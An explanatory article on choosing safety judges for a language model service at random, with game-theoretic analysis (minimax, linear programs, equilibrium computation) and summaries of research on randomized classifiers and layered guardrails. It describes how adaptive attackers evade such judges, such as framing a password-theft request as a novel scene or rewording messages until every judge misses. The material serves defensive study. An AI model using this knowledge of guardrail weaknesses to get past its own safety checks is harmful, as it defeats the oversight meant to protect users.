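# Randomly choosing which safety judges check each request: mixed strategies against adaptive attackers

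## What it means to choose safety judges at random

Companies that offer a chatbot often place checks between the user and the language model. Each check examines the user's request or the model's response and either blocks it or lets it through. A company with several checks can run the same ones on every request, or it can pick some at random each time, with odds set in advance. Random selection comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes also depend on other people's decisions. Airport police and spam filter designers were using it well before today's language models.

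### One request and five judges

A safety judge, which researchers usually call a guardrail, decides whether to flag a request or a response as harmful. It can be a set of written rules, a trained classifier or a second language model prompted for the task. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails for language models, distinguishes those that read the prompt before it reaches the model, those that read the finished response and those that inspect the model's internal state while it works. An attacker who wants harmful text has to get past both the judge and the model's own training to refuse, so a missed flag does not always mean a harmful answer.

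A service has a panel of five judges, A to E. To save money and time, it consults only two of them on each request and blocks the request if at least one of the two flags it, which is called the any-flag rule. A user asks for help with stealing passwords and presents the request as a scene in a novel. Judges A, B and C would miss it, but D and E would flag it.

If the service always runs A and B, the request goes through every time, and so does every other request for which the same disguise works, so the attacker needs to make the discovery only once. Suppose instead that the service draws a fresh pair at random from the five judges for each request. There are ten possible pairs, all equally likely. Only AB, AC and BC contain no judge that flags the request, so it has a three in ten chance of going through. In general, a request that gets past *k* of the five judges has a chance of *k*(*k*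 − 1)/20 against a random pair. The chances below assume that each judge always gives the same verdict on the same text.

| Judges that miss the request | Service always runs A and B | Service draws two of five | Service runs all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| A, B, C | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| A, B, C, D | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| C, D, E | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| A, B, C, D, E | 100% | 100% | 100% |

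Random selection lets through some requests that the fixed pair would have stopped, such as the one that C, D and E miss. It also can't stop a request that all five miss. How often such requests occur depends on transfer, the tendency of an attack built against one judge to work against another. Under the any-flag rule, running the full panel every time stops at least as many attacks as drawing a pair from it. The reasons to draw a pair are the cost of running the other three judges and the harmless requests they would block.

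A false alarm is a flag on a harmless request, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that the service flags. If only D objects to an innocent question about bleach, a service that always runs A and B answers it every time, while one that picks a pair at random draws D, and so refuses, four times in ten. A refused user can ask again and may well get an answer. An attacker can also retry, and a request with a 30% chance of passing each time will eventually get through if the service allows unlimited attempts.

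Latency is the delay that checking adds before the user gets an answer. Wang and colleagues measure it as the average response time with the guardrail minus the average without it. Two judges chosen at random from a panel of five take about as long as two fixed ones if all five are equally fast. If one judge on the panel is slow, the delay varies from request to request.

### Matching pennies

In game theory's standard simple model of this situation, two players each put down a coin at the same moment, heads or tails up. Player 1 wins a dollar from player 2 if the coins match and loses a dollar to player 2 if they differ. This is a zero-sum game because one player's gain always equals the other's loss.

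A pure strategy is a fixed choice, such as always showing heads. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each choice, such as 0.6 to heads and 0.4 to tails. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the opponent's strategy. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

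Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because whoever is losing would rather turn the coin over. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter, finds the equilibrium in mixed strategies as follows. Let player 1 show heads with probability *p* and player 2 with probability *q*. The coins match with probability

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *q*) + *p*(2*q* − 1).

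If *q* is exactly one half, the term with *p* vanishes and player 1 wins half the time whatever she does. If *q* is below one half, the expression falls as *p* rises, so her best response is to always show tails. But then player 2 does best by always showing heads, which contradicts the assumption that *q* is below one half. The same argument rules out any *q* above one half and, by symmetry, any *p* other than one half. The only equilibrium is therefore for both players to show heads half the time.

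Against an opponent who plays 50–50, player 1 wins equally often whatever she does. She tosses her coin so that player 2 can't exploit a bias in her choices. If she shows heads 60% of the time and player 2 learns this, player 2 will show tails every time, and the coins will match only 40% of the time. At 50%, player 2 has nothing to exploit, even if player 1 publishes her odds.

John von Neumann proved that every zero-sum game with two players and finitely many choices has such a point. Theorem of the Day's *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem* states that the largest average gain one player can guarantee equals the lowest limit the other can put on her average loss. This amount is called the value of the game, and each player has a mixed strategy that achieves it.

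With safety judges, player 1 is the service, which runs either judge A or judge B, and player 2 is an attacker with two attacks to choose from. Judge A flags one attack and misses the other; judge B does the reverse. A service that always runs the same judge loses every time to an attacker who knows which one it is, while a service that tosses a coin loses half the time. Each possible draw is a pure strategy, and the service's selection odds, the probability of each draw, are its mixed strategy. In a real panel, an attack may sometimes get past both judges. False alarms also hurt the service without helping the attacker, so the game is no longer strictly zero-sum.

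### A secret draw and a secret design

The attacker in this game is adaptive, meaning they know the defence and design attacks against it. They may have copies of all five judges to test messages on for as long as they like, and may know the exact selection odds. The only secret is which pair of judges will be drawn to read the next message.

By contrast, a company that relies on keeping its choice of judges secret loses its protection once an employee reveals the design or an outsider works it out from the pattern of refusals, and the company then has to build something new. With random selection, each draw applies to only one request, and knowing past draws doesn't help an attacker predict the next one, provided that the service uses a random number generator whose output outsiders cannot predict. If the service instead derived the draw from the text of the message by a known formula, the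 attacker could run the same formula and learn which judges would check the message.

Few real attackers will know this much. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) assume a similarly well-informed opponent when they propose randomised audits of training data. They concede that full knowledge of the audit policy is unrealistic, but defend the assumption as cautious because a policy that still works after a partial leak will probably work in milder conditions.

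*Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2008) reports an early experiment that isolates the effect of keeping a random choice secret. The researchers computed 100 alternative sets of weights for SpamAssassin, a spam filter that adds up the scores of 619 rules. Their simulated spammer knew all 100 sets and knew that the filter was equally likely to use any of them. The filter missed 19.55% of spam on average when the spammer also knew which set was in use, and 11.21% when the spammer did not. The rules and weights were the same in both cases, so the secrecy of the choice accounts for the difference. The simulation simplified the attack by letting the spammer lower any rule's score, with a penalty equal to the reduction, and the filter picked its weights once rather than afresh for each e-mail.

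Uncertainty helps because it makes the attacker's effort less effective. In an example from Biggio and colleagues, evading the filter is worth 5 to the attacker, and the filter uses a lax or a strict version of its decision rule with equal probability. A small change to the message takes effort worth 3 and gets past only the lax version, while a large change takes effort worth 6 and gets past both. An attacker who knows that the filter is using the lax version makes the small change and nets 2. An attacker who does not know expects 0.5 × 5 − 3 = −0.5 from the small change and 5 − 6 = −1 from the large one, and so leaves the message alone. This result depends on how much effort the changes take. If the large change took effort worth only 4, the attacker would make it every time and the random choice would give no protection.

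### Neighbouring methods

Random selection is easy to confuse with other techniques that use several judges or use chance. Majority voting consults every judge and adopts the majority verdict, so the attacker knows which judges the message will face. A cascade sends all traffic to a judge that uses little compute, then passes suspicious cases to judges that use more, in a fixed order.

Some defences add noise to the input, as SmoothLLM does to disrupt adversarial patterns. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) classifies SmoothLLM separately from added checkers such as LlamaGuard, a model that inspects responses. Random selection varies which judges read the text without changing the text itself.

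A language model can also produce different outputs from the same prompt by chance, which Wang and colleagues allow for in their formal definition of an attack. A prompted judge may therefore flag a message once and pass it the next time. But nobody set those odds with an attacker in mind, and the same judge, with the same weaknesses, reads the message both times.

### Where the idea comes from

Drawing two safety judges from five at random is the same kind of choice as drawing which roads into an airport to check. Police at Los Angeles International Airport had too few officers to watch every inbound road, and checking everything would have delayed travellers. Attackers could observe a fixed timetable of checkpoints and plan around it. In August 2007 the police began a trial of ARMOR, a program that picks the roads at random, such as roads 1 and 2 on Monday and roads 1 and 3 on Tuesday.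 *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, explains that the program gives more weight to places where an attack would do more harm, and sets the odds assuming that the attacker may know them.

Computer security has its own version, called moving target defence, in which the defender keeps changing a system's configuration so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) compares it to the shell game, where a player has to guess which cup covers the pea, and traces its forerunners to fault-tolerant software of the 1970s.

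In machine learning, Biggio and colleagues credit the suggestion to Barreno and others, who argued in 2006 for placing the decision boundary at random but did not test it. Spam filters and intrusion detectors suited the idea because many already combined scores from separate modules. *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) describes a spam classifier that used randomly selected subsets of features and kept 86.8% accuracy under attack, compared with 66.1% for a single classifier. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) derives randomised classifiers as the equilibrium of a game between attacker and defender.

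*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) lets the attacker randomise as well. Its classifiers were more robust than conventional ones on spam and on malware in PDF files, but the paper leaves open how much of the improvement came from randomisation. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes successful attacks on classifiers, including deep networks, in fields from computer vision to cybersecurity. Researchers have since studied randomised defences for image classifiers too.

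No published experiment appears to have chosen safety judges at random for a language model. The measured results come from classifiers of images, spam and malware. For language models, Kim and colleagues suggest using the mathematics of randomised patrols to audit training data, assign human and automated reviewers, and decide which model should handle which task, but they do not test it on safety judges.

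## The selection game and how its equilibrium is computed

To choose its selection odds, a service needs a list of attacks and an estimate of how often each attack gets past each group of judges the service might draw. It can then calculate the selection odds that minimize the attacker's best success rate. This calculation is easy when the list is short and accurate, but with a long list, most of the work is finding the attacks.

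### The payoff and the linear program

A draw *S* is a group of judges from the panel, such as A and D, and the service picks it with probability *q*(*S*). An attack succeeds if it evades every judge in the draw. Let *e*(*a*, *S*) be the probability that attack *a* does so. Against odds *q*, the attack's overall chance of success is

*u*(*a*, *q*) = Σ *q*(*S*) *e*(*a*, *S*),

where the sum runs over all the draws that the service allows. It can leave out those that cost too much, for instance by allowing only pairs.

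An attacker who knows the odds picks the attack with the highest *u*. The service therefore looks for the odds that make this maximum as small as possible, and the result is the value of the game:

*v* = min over *q* of [max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *q*)].

The service can rewrite this as a linear program, a problem in which the quantity to minimise and all the constraints are linear. The trick is to treat *v* as one more unknown:

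minimise *v*

subject to Σ *q*(*S*) *e*(*a*, *S*) ≤ *v* for every attack *a*,

Σ *q*(*S*) = 1, and *q*(*S*) ≥ 0 for every draw *S*.

The defender's program has one inequality for each attack and one unknown probability for each draw. The attacker solves the dual program, choosing probabilities *p*(*a*) for the attacks to maximise *w*, subject to Σ *p*(*a*) *e*(*a*, *S*) ≥ *w* for every draw *S*. By von Neumann's theorem, the smallest *v* equals the largest *w*.

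An evasion rate can lie between 0 and 1 because a prompted judge's verdicts vary, or because the attack is a method, such as presenting a request as a scene in a novel, that works for only some requests.

When a draw contains several judges, *e*(*a*, *S*) is the probability that all of them miss the same text, which depends on more than their separate evasion rates. For two judges with rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give it as

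*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two judges' misses. If each judge misses 30% of attacks, both miss 9% when ρ is 0, 19.5% when ρ is 0.5 and 30% when ρ is 1. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a stack of seven safeguards around an open-weight language model. Wherever the comparison was precise enough to tell, the estimate they had put together from separate measurements was lower than the success rate they measured against the whole stack. A service can avoid part of this error by running the whole panel on each test message and recording the verdicts side by side, which gives the joint rates for every possible draw.

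### Treating a draw as one classifier

Most of the theory concerns a defender who picks a single classifier at random. It also covers draws of several judges, because under the any-flag rule a group of judges behaves as one classifier. Suppose that judge *j* gives text *x* a score *g*ⱼ(*x*) and flags the text when the score is above zero. The draw flags the text when at least one of its judges does, which happens exactly when the largest score is above zero. The draw therefore has a score of its own,

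*g*_S(*x*) = the largest *g*ⱼ(*x*) among the judges *j* in *S*,

and follows the same rule as a single judge. Picking two judges from five amounts to picking one classifier from ten. Some theorems require each classifier's score to be a continuous function of the input. The largest of several continuous functions is also continuous, so draws meet that condition whenever the judges do.

This works only if all the judges receive the same text. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a safeguard that alters the prompt changes the next one's input. A draw that includes such a safeguard is still a single classifier, but the service has to treat each order of the judges as a separate draw.

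### Two judges and two attacks

Take a service that can afford one judge per request and has two to choose from. The evasion rates in this example are invented.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Attack 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the service always runs A, the attacker uses attack 1 and succeeds 90% of the time. If it always runs B, the attacker uses attack 2 and succeeds 80% of the time. B is therefore the best single judge.

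Now let the service run A with probability *p* and B otherwise. The two attacks succeed at these rates:

attack 1: 0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.6*p*

attack 2: 0.2*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p*

The first rate rises with *p* and the second falls, so the larger of the two is lowest where they are equal. Setting 0.3 + 0.6*p* = 0.8 − 0.6*p* gives *p* = 5/12, and both attacks then succeed 55% of the time. Random selection therefore cuts the attacker's success rate from 80% to 55%. A fair coin would be slightly worse, because attack 1 would succeed 60% of the time.

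An attacker who uses each attack half the time succeeds at a rate of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 against A and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55 against B. The attacker can therefore guarantee 0.55 whatever the service does. The service can also hold every attack to 0.55, so neither side can do better, and 0.55 is the value of the game.

Odds such as 5/12 come from treating each attack's success as the payoff. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, use a different payoff and get a different result. Their defender also chooses between two classifiers, but weighs ordinary accuracy against the error an attacker makes when trying to reconstruct the decision rule. If the classifiers disagree on a share Δ of inputs, and the defender uses the less accurate one with probability *p*, that error is Δ times the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. The error rises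 until *p* reaches one half and then falls, while the loss of accuracy grows linearly throughout. Except in ties, the best choice is therefore either to use each classifier half the time or to always use the more accurate one. Vorobeychik and Li found much the same pattern in several models of how the attacker then manipulates the classifiers.

Suppose the attacker also has attack 3, which gets past each judge 60% of the time. The value of the game rises to at least 0.6, because this attack succeeds at the same rate whichever judge is chosen. Any *p* between 1/3 and 1/2 keeps the success rates of attacks 1 and 2 at or below 0.6, so the value is exactly 0.6. The service still gains from random selection, but less than before.

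If attack 3 instead gets past each judge 80% of the time, the value of the game is 0.8. Always running B gives the attacker the same success rate, so random selection gains nothing, even though attacks 1 and 2 are unchanged. How much the service gains depends on whether one attack works well against all the judges the service might select.

The value is an average over draws, so it doesn't guarantee the outcome of any particular request. Two papers on training language models disagree about how much such an average guarantees. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) treats an attacking model and a defending model as players in a zero-sum game and proves that the defender's responses are safe at equilibrium, but concedes that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. *MAGIC* (2026) objects that this result holds only for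 the average over possible responses, so an individual response could still be unsafe. Random selection has the same limit. At the 5/12 odds, a message that only A would miss gets through whenever the service picks A.

The average holds whatever the attacker does, even if the attacker plays badly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* proves a similar guarantee for a non-zero-sum game in which the players' best responses match those of a zero-sum game. If the defender plays her equilibrium strategy, her expected payoff never falls below its equilibrium level.

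### Drawing *k* judges from *m*

The earlier formula for pairs drawn from five judges extends to draws of any size from any panel, as long as all draws of that size are equally likely. Suppose the panel has *m* judges, an attack evades *t* of them for certain, and the service draws *k*. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, there are C(*m*, *k*) possible draws. The attack gets through only if all *k* judges are among the *t* that miss it, which is true of C(*t*, *k*) draws. Its chance of success is therefore

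C(*t*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*).

For a panel of five and an attack that evades three of them:

| Judges drawn (*k*) | Draws that miss the attack | Possible draws | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Each extra judge helps more than it would if the verdicts were independent. Two judges both miss the attack with probability 0.3, compared with 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 under independence. Once the service has drawn one judge that misses the attack, only two of the remaining four miss it, so the second judge misses it half the time. A draw of four always includes a judge that flags the attack, because only three of the five miss it.

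Equal odds are the service's best choice if the attacker has a matching attack for every group of *t* judges. The attacker can then pick one of these groups at random, with equal odds. Any given draw of *k* judges lies inside C(*m* − *k*, *t* − *k*) of the C(*m*, *t*) groups, a fraction equal to C(*t*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*). For *k* = 2 in the table, this fraction is C(3, 1) / C(5, 3) = 3/10. The attacker can therefore guarantee a rate of 0.3, and the service can't lower it by favouring some pairs.

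The judges on a real panel are rarely equally strong. If the only attack in circulation evades A, B and C, the service can stop it by always including D or E. Choosing judges with equal odds would let the attack through three times in ten, so the service should do that only when it has no idea which judges are weak.

### Attacks without end

Von Neumann's theorem guarantees an equilibrium only in games with finitely many choices, and an attacker who can alter an image by any small amount has infinitely many. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies this game for classifiers that sort inputs into two classes. The attacker may move every input up to a fixed distance. The defender's loss is the adversarial risk, which is the average error rate when the attacker alters every input in the most harmful way allowed.

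They prove that the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies if the attacker pays a penalty, however small, either for each input it alters or for how far it moves the inputs. With a penalty on each altered input, the attacker moves only inputs close enough to the classifier's boundary to cross it. Positive inputs leave a strip just inside the positive side, and negative inputs cross into it. The defender then does better by labelling that strip negative, but this shifts the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one. As in matching pennies, the losing side always has a reason to change its strategy.

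The result depends on the penalty. Without it, an attacker has no reason to leave any input unchanged and may push all of them towards the boundary. Pinot and colleagues show that for two classes with bell-shaped distributions on a line, the best boundary can then stay where it was before the attack, which gives a trivial pure equilibrium. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) proves that approximate pure equilibria exist when there is no penalty.

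Pinot and colleagues also prove that a random choice between two classifiers can beat any single one. They take a classifier, find the best attack on it, and build a second classifier that does as well as possible against that attack. If the defender picks between the two at random, choosing the first with high enough probability, the attacker's best penalised result is strictly lower than against the first classifier alone. They used images to test a method based on this theorem.

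This result gives only limited support for choosing safety judges at random, because the second classifier in the proof is built specifically to resist the attack that beats the first, whereas a service usually has to use judges that already exist. In the example where an attack gets past each judge 80% of the time, no random mix of A and B does better than B alone. To improve on B, the service would have to add a new judge that catches that attack.

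The theorem also implies that an attack designed to work on every classifier in a very large mathematical family can't do as well as one tailored to the classifier in use. But a real panel of five judges is much smaller than that family, so a single message may still get past all of them.

Pinot and colleagues left open whether the game has an equilibrium when both sides can randomise. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, settle the question for an attacker who faces no penalty. Their toy example places all inputs at three points on a line. The half at 0 are negative, and the quarter at −1 and the quarter at 1 are positive. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. Of the two classifiers, one labels everything left of −1/2 positive, and the other labels everything right of 1/2 positive.

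Without an attack, each classifier gets a quarter of the inputs wrong. Against the left-hand classifier, the attacker moves inputs from 0 to −1 and from −1 to 0. The inputs at 1 are already on the wrong side, so the classifier now gets every input wrong and its adversarial risk is 1. By symmetry, the right-hand classifier also has an adversarial risk of 1.

If the defender chooses between the two classifiers by coin toss, the attack still succeeds on every positive input, because both classifiers get these inputs wrong at 0. Moving a negative input to −1 fools only the left-hand classifier, and moving it to 1 fools only the right-hand one, so either move works half the time. The risk falls to 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. If the attacker also tosses a coin to decide which way to move negative inputs, the defender can't get the risk below 3/4 by favouring one classifier, and the two strategies form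 an equilibrium.

The coin toss improves on the two available classifiers, but a classifier that labelled everything negative would have a lower risk of 1/2, because it would be wrong only about the positive half. Random selection makes the best use of an existing panel, and a different panel may help more.

Meunier and colleagues' main theorem extends the result to a broad class of games. If the loss is bounded and meets a continuity condition, the lowest risk that a randomising defender can guarantee equals the highest risk that a randomising attacker can guarantee. Strategies arbitrarily close to equilibrium therefore always exist. An exact equilibrium exists when the set of classifiers is finite, which holds for a panel because it has only finitely many possible draws. They also show that an attacker who already knows the defender's odds can do as well with a single best attack as by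 randomising. The attacker needs to randomise only when the defender could otherwise adapt to the attack.

The problem is simpler in principle for text, because only finitely many messages exist below a given length. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), which studies sequential attacks on language models, sets up a finite zero-sum game and applies von Neumann's theorem directly. Each player randomises over complete plans for the interaction. Randomising separately at each step is not always equivalent if the defender doesn't remember everything that came before.

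### Finding the odds when the list of attacks is long

The best odds exist, but a service still has to find them. Choosing five judges from a panel of 20 gives a manageable 15,504 possible draws. But the linear program needs an inequality for each possible message, and there are far too many messages to list.

Constraint generation gets round this by adding attacks as the service needs them. The service solves the program for a short list, searches for the attack that does best against the resulting odds, adds it to the list and solves again. It stops when the search finds nothing that beats the program's value. In the example with two judges and an attack 3 that gets past each of them 60% of the time, a service that starts with attack 1 alone would go through these steps:

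| Attacks on the list | Probability of drawing A | Value from the program | Best attack against these odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | Attack 2, at 0.80 |
| 1, 2 | 5/12 | 0.55 | Attack 3, at 0.60 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 5/12 | 0.60 | Attack 3, at 0.60 |

The true value always lies between the values in the last two columns, so the service can stop early if those are close enough. In the last step, any probability from 1/3 to 1/2 would work, so the service can keep the probability it already has.

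*Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) uses constraint generation for tasks such as intrusion detection. Its linear program is too large to solve directly, so the method also approximates the defender's decision rule with a small set of functions. The resulting odds are close to optimal but not exact. Loiseau and Roussillon (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, assume the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants and may use any classifier. The number of possible classifiers is exponential in the number of possible inputs, which is exponential in the number of features. They avoid listing the classifiers by deriving a formula for the ones that occur in equilibrium.

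Multiplicative weights is an alternative that needs no linear program. The service starts with equal odds on all draws. In each round it finds the best attack against the current odds, then reduces the weight of each draw according to how often that attack evades it. In the example with only attacks 1 and 2, attack 1 is the better choice against equal odds, with a success rate of 0.6. It evades A more often than it evades B, so A loses more weight, and with a small step A's probability drops from 50% to about 48%. A's probability keeps falling until it is below 5/12, when attack 2 becomes the better choice and the updates push it back up. The average of the odds over all rounds approaches the equilibrium.

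*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) uses this method to look for the attacker's best mix of image alterations against a defender who may choose any classifier from a known set. With *n* classifiers, the method comes within δ of the value of the game after a number of rounds proportional to (ln *n*)/δ². Going from 10 draws to 15,504 therefore multiplies the number of rounds by only about four.

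Perdomo and Singer tested the method on five ready-made image-recognition networks and 100 images that all five had labelled correctly. They scored each attack by the accuracy of the network that did best on each image, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. An attack on the average of the five networks left an accuracy of 55%. The best single alteration they found against a defender who chose among the networks with equal odds left 36%, and the randomised attack left 24.2%. No selection odds over those five networks could do better than 24.2% against the randomised attack, and a defender using equal odds would have labelled only about 15% of the images correctly.

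Meunier and colleagues give a similar procedure for the defender. Each round, it lowers each classifier's probability in proportion to its error under the current best attack, then adjusts the probabilities to add up to 1. Their proven bound on the number of rounds grows linearly with the number of classifiers rather than logarithmically, so the procedure is less attractive for large panels.

All three methods require finding the best attack against the current odds, which nobody can do exactly on a large scale. Meunier and colleagues note that this is usually NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Perdomo and Singer prove a similar result for simple linear classifiers when the number of classifiers grows with the size of the input, though the problem is manageable for a small, fixed number. In practice, the service has to use a search that may miss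 the best attack. When it does, the last column of the table above is no longer an upper limit on the attacker's success. Under Meunier and colleagues' guarantee, if the search misjudges the classifiers' error rates by up to δ, the final risk can be up to 2δ higher.

### Learning the odds from experience

A service that can't estimate the evasion rates in advance could try to learn its selection odds from the results. This is a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. In each round, the defender tries one option and sees only that option's result.

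*Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs* (Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri, 2023) applies this approach to moving target defence, in which the configurations might be different databases. Standard bandit algorithms guarantee that regret, the difference between the defender's total result and that of the best fixed option, grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero. In a zero-sum game, the defender's average result converges to the value of the game.

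The guarantee no longer holds when switching carries a penalty and the attacker reacts to past choices. The usual definition of regret compares the defender with a fixed option against the attacks that actually took place, but an attacker who had faced that option all along would have behaved differently. A stricter measure, policy regret, accounts for this. Viswanathan and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can keep policy regret from growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

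They therefore propose two rules of thumb and test them in simulations. FPL-MTD keeps an estimate of how well each configuration performs, adds random noise, subtracts a penalty for switching and picks the configuration with the highest result. It occasionally picks one at random to keep learning. FPL-MaxMin also uses the list of vulnerabilities and scores each configuration by its worst vulnerability.

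In a test with four configurations, a strategy with full information about both sides' payoffs did poorly because it switched about 500 times in 1,000 rounds. In larger tests with 10 to 20 configurations, the two rules roughly matched that strategy, although they started with no information about payoffs. These results come from simulated attacks on computer systems, with damage scores based on a public database of vulnerabilities.

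In the conference version of their 2021 paper, Roussillon and Loiseau report that a defender can also learn the equilibrium classifiers from feedback after each decision, with very little regret.

Safety judges differ from these systems in two ways. Switching may take almost no time or computation if the service keeps all its judges loaded, which removes one difficulty. Feedback is the bigger problem, because a bandit algorithm needs to know the result of each round, but a harmful request that gets past the judges looks to the service like an ordinary one. Someone would have to review a sample of the requests that passed, and the service could update its odds only as fast as the reviews came in. Learned odds also depend on past draws and results, so an attacker could use attack 1 until the service shifts towards B and then change to attack 2.

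### Attacks missing from the list

Whichever method the service uses, it can calculate odds only for attacks it knows about. Each attack adds an inequality to the linear program, so leaving one out can lower the program's value or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Errors in measuring the evasion rates can make the service look more or less safe than it is, whereas a missing attack can only make it look safer.

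Suppose the service knows attacks 1 and 2, draws A with probability 5/12 and expects to concede 0.55. An attacker then finds a new method that gets past A 30% of the time and B 95% of the time. Its success rate is 5/12 × 0.3 + 7/12 × 0.95, or about 0.68. If the service had known about this attack, it would have drawn A with probability 0.52 and conceded about 0.61. The new attack therefore accounts for the rise from 0.55 to 0.61, and the outdated odds account for the rise from 0.61 to 0.68. In general, the true value of the game lies between the value the program computes and the success rate of the best attack against the resulting odds.

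Average evasion rates can also hide attacks that are missing from the service's table. If attack 1 gets past A for 90% of requests and past B for 30%, then at least 20% of requests get past both. An attacker with copies of the judges can look for one of these requests, or reword a message until both judges miss it. If the judges always give the same verdict on the same text, that message succeeds every time, whatever the odds of picking each judge. The table has no row for that message because it records methods, not individual messages.

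In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, the measured effectiveness of a guard model, a language model trained to classify prompts and responses, depended heavily on the attack. They first used a genetic search, which combines and mutates stock sentences placed before a harmful request. The guard model cut this attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. They then used an attacking model that rewrites its own prompts, which succeeded 19% of the time against the same guard model with one thirtieth of the search budget. A service that had set its odds of choosing each judge using only the genetic search would have relied far too heavily on the guard model.

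## When random selection beats the best single judge

The linear program for the selection game assumes the attacker chooses one method and uses it on every request. A more patient attacker rewords each request separately until it gets past the judges. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, study this attacker against a defender who picks one classifier at random for each input. They prove when choosing randomly between two classifiers beats using the better one, and they put an upper limit on the gain from a larger set. Their experiments use image classifiers, but their theorems hold for any classifiers. The examples below apply the theorems to safety judges, using invented numbers. Under the any-flag rule, a group of judges acts as one classifier, so the theorems also cover a service that draws pairs of judges.

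### How the risk depends on the odds

An attacker can reword a harmful request in any way that would still get them what they want. Each rewording gets past some judges and not others. If the service draws judge *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, a rewording succeeds with probability equal to the sum of *q*ᵢ over the judges that miss it. The attacker knows these probabilities and sends the rewording with the largest sum. The adversarial risk, η, is that largest sum averaged over all requests.

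An attacker may have millions of rewordings to choose from, but with *M* judges there are only 2^*M* possible groups of judges that a rewording can get past. The attacker therefore compares a finite number of sums, each a linear function of the odds. The largest of several linear functions is piecewise linear, meaning that its graph is made of flat pieces that meet at creases, and it is convex, or bowl-shaped. An average of such functions has the same two properties, so the adversarial risk is a piecewise linear convex function of the odds.

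Because the risk is a convex function of the odds, a search that can no longer lower the risk by making small changes to the odds has found the best ones. Convexity also means that the risk of a random mix never exceeds the weighted average of the judges' separate risks. Mixing equally strong judges therefore can't increase the risk and may lower it. Averaging the judges' scores, however, can increase the risk. Dbouk and Shanbhag give an example with two classifiers and two inputs, where each classifier is narrowly right about one input and badly wrong about the other, so the average of their scores is wrong about both.

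### Two judges

Suppose the attacker can get 50% of harmful requests past judge A and 60% past judge B, so the judges' risks are 0.5 and 0.6. For 30% of requests, one rewording fools A and another fools B, but no rewording fools both. The table shows one way to divide 100 requests that fits these figures.

| What the attacker can do | Requests | Successes if always A | Successes if always B | Average successes with a coin toss |
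|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fool A or B, but only with different rewordings | 30 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Fool both with the same rewording | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fool only A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Fool only B | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Fool neither | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 60 | 40 |

The coin toss lowers the risk to 0.4. All of the gain comes from the first row, where the attacker has to guess which judge will read the message. Writing *s* for the share of requests in that row, the risk with a coin toss is

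(η_A + η_B − *s*) / 2,

which here is (0.5 + 0.6 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.4.

Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that some random mix beats the better judge if and only if *s* is larger than the difference between the two risks. In that case, choosing each judge with probability one half beats every other mix. Otherwise, the service can do no better than always running the better judge.

To see why, let *p* be the probability of drawing A. While *p* is below one half, the attacker aims at B on the requests in the first row. As *p* increases, the risk from those requests falls at rate *s*, while the risk from the other requests changes at rate η_A − η_B. Once *p* passes one half, the attacker switches to A, and the risk from the first-row requests rises at rate *s* instead. If *s* is larger than the size of η_A − η_B, the total risk falls until *p* reaches one half and then rises. Otherwise, it moves in the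 same direction throughout, and its minimum is at *p* = 0 or *p* = 1.

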